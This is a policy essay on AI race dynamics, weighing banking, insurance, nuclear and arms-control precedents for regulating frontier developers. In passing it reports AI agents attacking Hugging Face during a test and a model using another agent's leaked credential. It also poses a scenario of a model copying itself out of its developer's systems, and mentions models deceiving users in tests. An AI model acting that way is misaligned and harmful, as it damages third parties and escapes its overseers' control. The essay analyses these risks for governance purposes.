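Karpf's deeper objection is that companies should not decide how fast to go, even if their leaders mean well. He doubts that embedded evaluators will be independent without government power behind them. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work inside banks because the law requires it. Karpf argues that evaluators at an AI company might earn a fifth as much as the employees around them and would eventually apply for jobs there. If the companies' funders matched those salaries, the evaluators would have another reason to be lenient. Karpf compares this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

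Karpf was writing about the first essay. In the second, Amodei asked for mandatory evaluators, licensed outside testers and government power to block both releases and internal training. Lifland expects bitter disputes over how to use that power, but supports it because he thinks the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic can end its waits whenever it likes.

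## Where the comparison with banking holds and where it fails

Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside large banks when he proposed embedded evaluators. Whether tools from banking would suit AI developers depends partly on whether the two industries create danger in the same way. The table lists the main reasons banks fail at the same time and the closest counterpart to each in AI.

| Mechanism in banking | AI counterpart | Strength of the comparison |
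|---|---|---|
| Uncounted harm to others | Developers gain from speed while the public bears most of the danger | Strong, but not specific to banking |
| Reputational herding | Managers avoid delays and precautions that rivals do without | Plausible, with little direct evidence |
| Common exposure | Developers share tests, training methods and suppliers | Strong, with direct evidence from 2026 |
| Contagion | One developer's failure damages the others | Strong for money and reputation, weak for safety |
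| Expected rescue | Companies hope for government help if several fail together | Weak |

### Uncounted harm and the fear of standing alone

A developer, like a bank or a factory that pollutes a river, has little reason to consider the harm it could do to others. When a bank fails, much of the harm passes through other banks, so regulators need to look at all of them together. A dangerous AI model could harm the public directly without disrupting other developers. The lack of incentive to prevent harm to others is therefore a good reason to regulate each developer, but a weaker reason to regulate them as a system.

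Managers at AI companies might also copy rivals to protect their careers, and this temptation may be stronger for safety decisions than for investments. In the earlier example based on Scharfstein and Stein's model, a manager who is certain that her colleague has made the wrong choice does better to dissent if employers will learn the outcome. They will then think her 53% likely to be able, compared with 46% if she had made the same mistake.

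But employers may never learn whether a safety decision was right, because a skipped test might have found nothing. If they see only the two managers' choices, they will put the chance that she is competent at 33% if she disagrees with the other manager and 60% if she agrees. So she does better to agree, even though she knows the choice is wrong.

The evidence that career concerns affect whether managers copy their competitors comes from fund managers, not AI companies. Some AI developers also recruit staff by presenting themselves as more careful than their competitors, which gives their managers a reason to act differently from them.

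### Shared weaknesses

The direct evidence is strongest for common exposure, since one mistake in Irregular's tests led several developers' models to attack a real website. AI can also create more closely shared exposure than banking does, because a developer may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same weaknesses. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, whereas 700 loan officers at one bank would be unlikely to make the same mistake in the same week. Counting only developers therefore understates how many decisions could go wrong together.

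Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that agents at different firms may settle on similar strategies without any agreement, because developers trained them on overlapping data. They say that correlated behaviour among people, by contrast, is always intentional. That claim is too strong, since the hedge funds of August 2007 sold at the same time without meaning to. But agents could make the problem worse by reacting more quickly than people.

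### How one failure could reach other developers

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) traces systemic risk in finance to five sources: liquidity mismatches (such as short-term debt funding long-term investments), common exposures, links between institutions, a lack of substitutes, and leverage. Most of these apply to the finances of AI companies. Common exposures and a lack of substitutes also apply to their models, but the links between developers are much weaker than those between banks. A bank loses money when another bank fails to repay it, whereas a developer's models are usually unaffected when a rival's model behaves dangerously.

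Some safety failures could still spread between developers. A developer that trains a model on a rival's outputs may copy the rival's flaws. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, OpenAI's model used an access credential that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. An attack on a platform such as Hugging Face, where many companies share models, could affect several developers at once.

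Reputation is probably the strongest link. Trout compares AI with nuclear power, where operators in the United States realised after the Three Mile Island accident that they were "hostages of each other". One careless plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. A disaster at one AI developer could similarly bring restrictions on the others, so each has some reason to want its rivals to be careful. But each can leave the work of protecting the industry's reputation to its rivals.

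### Why the hope of a rescue matters less

In the earlier banking example, each bank saved 9 by choosing the same asset as the other, because the state would cover its loss of 100 if both failed. Suppose a developer would also lose 100, but only 30 of that is debt the state could pay. The other 70 is lost customers, staff and technical advantage, which the state could not restore. Taking the same risk as a rival would then save the developer only 2.7.

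Trout points out that a government can relieve a company of costs it has caused without bailing it out, by providing emergency services, relief for victims or favourable contracts. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response, but Trout, in a brief review, found little government help beyond that. A disaster that turned the public against AI would also make a rescue less likely.

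### What has no close counterpart in banking

When a single failure is enough for catastrophe, variety among developers does not protect the public. Suppose the five developers in the earlier calculation all adopted a new safety method that halves each one's yearly risk from 2% to 1%, but that fails for all of them if it fails at all. The chance of at least one failure drops from 9.6% to 1%, while the chance of five at once rises from almost nothing to 1%. The method greatly reduces the risk of an escaped pathogen, but makes it more likely that hospitals lose all their AI suppliers at once. Goodhart and Wagner's advice to encourage diversity among banks therefore applies to only some of the dangers from AI.

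Central banks can stop a run by lending to a bank whose assets are sound but hard to sell quickly. Deposit insurance can work without paying out, because depositors who trust it have no reason to run. Nobody can give a developer back the months it has lost in a race, or recall a pathogen once it is released. The closest equivalent to deposit insurance in the race models is Tan's guarantee that the loser would receive 40% of the value of AGI, which would remove much of the reason to hurry. But the winner would have to pay, and by then it might be too powerful for anyone to force it to.

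Bank regulators can study decades of failures and loan losses. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and a few years without one is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If five developers each worked for three years without a catastrophe, that would give 15 developer-years of data. At 95% confidence, and assuming independent failures, this would rule out only yearly risks above about 18% per developer. To rule out risks above 2%, the same five developers would need about 30 years without a catastrophe, even if the technology never changed.

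Sparse data may be a smaller problem for insurers than dangers nobody has imagined. Trout examined how insurers priced four kinds of catastrophe and found that they did fairly well with known dangers they could not measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic took them by surprise.

Developers can also benefit one another through safety research, a kind of shared benefit that bank regulation does little to encourage. Suppose a safety method costs 10 to develop and would save each of five developers 4. Together they would save 20, but none would pay 10 to save 4. Trout argues that this problem discourages exploratory safety research in particular, because a company pays the whole cost in advance and its rivals can copy the result. Public grants or a shared research fund might solve this problem,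 but rules that restrain risky behaviour would not.

### Resident supervisors and embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could do much of what bank supervisors do, because they could see problems before outsiders do. Amodei wants them to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. Reed and colleagues find that regulation can give companies a reason not to monitor their AI closely, since monitoring produces evidence that they knew about problems, and without that evidence they can claim ignorance. Embedded evaluators could weaken this incentive by making ignorance harder to claim.

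A bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but an evaluator who found that a model deceived users in 1% of tests would have no agreed limit to compare that rate with. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had clear standards and legal powers, and they still did not get the bank to fix its problems in time. Evaluators who work inside an AI company at its invitation would have less power to insist on changes.

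Developers may also end up sharing an evaluator, because few organisations have the necessary skills. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a certain flaw. If five developers rely on the same evaluator, there is a 20% chance that nobody finds it. With five evaluators who work independently and share their findings, the chance is only about 0.03%. But a single evaluator can compare companies more easily. Having evaluators take turns, as state and federal bank examiners do in the United States, could provide some of the benefits of both arrangements.

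### Charges on computing power or risk

A capital surcharge makes a bank's owners put up more of their own money, which can absorb losses and gives them more to lose. Trout doubts that a similar rule would change much at AI companies, and guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident.

The scale of AI spending in 2026 supports this guess. If holding $20 billion in cash cost a company 5% a year, the rule would cost it $1 billion a year. That is less than 1% of the roughly $108 billion a year that Anthropic has promised to pay until the end of 2030, nearly all of it for computing power. The cash would help compensate victims but do little to slow the race.

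A charge on computing power would make training more expensive and might slow developers down, but it would not make them more careful with each model. In the earlier two-developer example, skipping the safety tests gains a developer 20 and causes society an expected loss of 30. The developer would pay the charge on training either way, so it would still gain by skipping the tests. It might gain even more than before, because the tests also use computing power and would add to the charge. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that developers with fewer resources may cut their spending on safety, so the charge could also make a concentrated industry less safe.

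A charge of 30 for skipping the tests would remove the incentive, but a regulator, like an insurer, would have trouble detecting and pricing the shortcut. Developers would also try to lower their measured risk without lowering their actual risk, much as European banks reduced some activities just before the date on which regulators calculated their surcharges.

For disasters too large for private insurers, Trout has suggested that the government could charge developers a premium based on their risk. If the disaster could kill everyone, the premium would be a tax on risk rather than useful insurance, because nobody would be left to compensate. The government could spend the money on safety.

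### Stress tests and a registry of crisis plans

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, a register of emergency plans for what happens after a safety measure fails. An independent panel would choose the emergencies. One might be a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but fails to improve itself any further, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they would commit. Drills would test the plans, and a public authority would look for gaps between them.

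For example, a developer might plan for its cloud company to shut down escaped copies of a model within an hour, while the cloud company plans to wait for a court order. If both filed their plans, they could settle the disagreement before an emergency.

Bank stress tests are more demanding than the registry would be, because regulators make their own estimates and can order a weak bank to raise capital. The registry would mostly collect organisations' own accounts of what they would do in a disaster, and regulators could not use these to calculate how much harm it would cause. The registry is closer to a living will, the plan that a large US bank must file for its own orderly closure. In 2016, US regulators decided that the living wills of five large banks were not credible. A plan may also go unused, as in 2023, when the Swiss authorities had one for Credit Suisse but arranged a sale to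 UBS instead.

Mengesha expects some of the same problems. Companies might file plans they cannot or will not carry out, or treat a plan as a substitute for preparing. They might also influence which emergencies the panel chooses. Besides the bonds companies could forfeit, Mengesha would offer rewards for good plans, such as access to public computing power or a better chance of winning government contracts.

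Stress tests made the portfolios of large US banks more alike. Similarly, if every AI developer prepares for the same published emergencies, they may all be unprepared for others. Unannounced drills could reduce this risk. The registry would not remove the reasons for racing, but it could start before there is a global agreement, with a set of emergencies, some willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

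Financial regulators may get a related tool sooner. According to Reed and colleagues, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has called for AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. These would cover financial firms that use AI and might show how many banks depend on the same developer, but not how carefully that developer works.

### Insurance and liability

Insurance can make a company more or less careful. An insured company has less reason to prevent accidents it won't have to pay for, but its insurer has a reason to inspect it, charge it for taking risks, or refuse to cover it. Trout expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophes that hurt people who are not customers, where market pressure is weakest.

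Insurers are unlikely to offer much of this coverage without government intervention. Existing policies almost always exclude losses from war-like acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout estimates that the private market can cover a single company for no more than about $20 billion. Requiring developers to have insurance could help, but the details matter:

| | A weak requirement | Trout's preferred requirement |
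|---|---|---|
| Who must have insurance | Many developers and companies that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| What it covers | Mainly ordinary accidents | Specified catastrophes, including those that insurers usually exclude |
| Minimum coverage | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who can provide it | Any insurer, including a company's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers, and not a company's own subsidiary |

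Insurers told Trout that coverage of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6–10% of the insured amount. Insurers might not offer coverage above about $500 million. If developers did not form the jointly owned insurer, or mutual, that Trout prefers, the government could require insurance companies to share the risk among themselves.

At premiums of 6–10%, coverage of $2 billion would cost $120–200 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter averaged about $186 million a day, so the difference between the lowest and highest premium is about ten hours' revenue. That is too little to make a developer give up a lead of several weeks. An insurer would have much more influence if it could stop a company from operating legally by refusing coverage.

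Insurers would also find it hard to tell which developer was safer. Trout accepts this objection but points out that insurers could still require particular precautions. They could also charge companies more for operating on a larger scale, which might discourage them from deploying models too widely or too quickly.

Competitors in the US nuclear industry have organised something similar. After the Three Mile Island accident, plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and tells operators how to improve. They also formed a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections to help set premiums. Trout describes how the institute once forced out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

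But the operators built this system only after a serious accident. They already had liability insurance when it happened, and since 1975 the law had also required each of them to contribute to the cost of a major accident at any plant. The prospect of paying after a disaster had not been enough to make them police one another. The system also depends on a government regulator that can revoke a plant's licence, so it only weakly supports leaving AI safety to the industry.

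The liability rule affects an insurer's incentives. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care, and courts often judge this by the industry's usual precautions. An insurer that covered every frontier developer could then save money by keeping those precautions modest. This would reinforce the drift that Barkett and colleagues describe, in which common practice becomes the standard. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so its insurer gains from safer methods that nobody yet uses. Both rules work poorly when victims cannot trace the harm to a particular company.

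### Patent races, arms control and climate cooperation

A patent race is a better comparison for the struggle to be first. Companies hurry because only the first inventor gets the patent, and they may waste money duplicating one another's work. But they seldom endanger the public by inventing something too soon, and they may race less than the theory predicts. *Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) studied ten large drug companies and found that, after accounting for common causes, their research spending was only weakly related to their rivals'. Each company's research was also more productive when rivals did more related work. AI developers may also learn from one another. An AI developer that comes second can still sell its product, whereas a patent may stop a rival from doing so.

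Arms control is a more useful comparison than banking for working out how rivals could check an agreement to slow down. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union each station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The inspectors could check large shipments without learning everything that happened inside. Evaluators could check an agreement among AI developers in a similar way, but they would also have to watch the computers, because software is easier to copy and move than a missile.

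Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, judges AI less favourable for cooperation than successful arms control on most of eight dimensions. Dasdan's index also ranks the governance of transformative AI as a harder coordination problem than climate change, nuclear weapons or bank runs. The index is a rough guide, because it depends on Dasdan's own ratings of how strongly each problem meets five conditions. A computer has checked the arithmetic, but that does not show that the ratings are right. Dasdan also notes the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that small groups can often manage a shared resource if they can monitor one another and impose graduated penalties. Frontier developers are a small group, but they have only begun to build ways to monitor one another.

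Climate cooperation is a good comparison when every developer adds to a shared danger and nobody knows the safe limit. Barrett and Dannenberg designed their threshold experiments with climate change in mind. But climate change comes from billions of sources over many decades, while only a few companies build frontier AI. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals may therefore be a better model than agreements on carbon dioxide. A few manufacturers made most of these chemicals, and the treaty restricted trade in them with countries that didn't join. Those countries lost part of their market, so they gained less from other countries' restraint.

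### If people and organisations set the pace

Many race arguments assume that the first company to build a much more capable AI will quickly gain an enormous advantage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how quickly it does so. For example, AI might make drug discovery much faster while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

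If they are right, being first is worth less and developers have less reason to race. In Gan's model, the winner's prize is half of the industry's value. A developer agrees to a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would cut the industry's cumulative hazard by about 8.3%. If slow adoption reduced the prize to a quarter of the industry's value, a cut of about 4.5% would be enough.

This would change developers' behaviour only if they believed it. Trout points out that many AI company leaders describe AGI in existential terms, and that this belief encourages racing whether or not it is true. Investors who expect rapid growth add to the pressure to race.

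Slow adoption also gives little protection against dangers that do not depend on customers using a model. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A company can also use a new model to build the next one without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it, so recursive self-improvement could avoid many of the obstacles that slow AI elsewhere.

Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the AI agents' papers. This is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, because that estimate concerns well-specified tasks. How far AI can speed up its own development depends partly on how much of AI research is well specified.

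AI adoption is not slow in every field where safety matters. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, faster than people can guard against the risks. Competition among the companies that use AI could shorten the time society has to prepare.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide useful time, but they criticise people who treat it as the main way to stay safe. They consider resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. Governments, hospitals and power companies can improve resilience without an agreement among developers, and it would help no matter which developer's model failed.

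However, better preparation for a disaster could make racing more attractive. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal countries can sustain a joint pause only if the harm each would suffer in a disaster is at least 1.59 times the value of a safe victory. If better preparation reduced that harm from 2 times the value to 1, each country would do better by racing, and the safe pause would give way to a race with a 15% chance of disaster. Companies might react in the same way if preparation protected their own profits. They would have less reason to if they still had to pay for the harm they caused.
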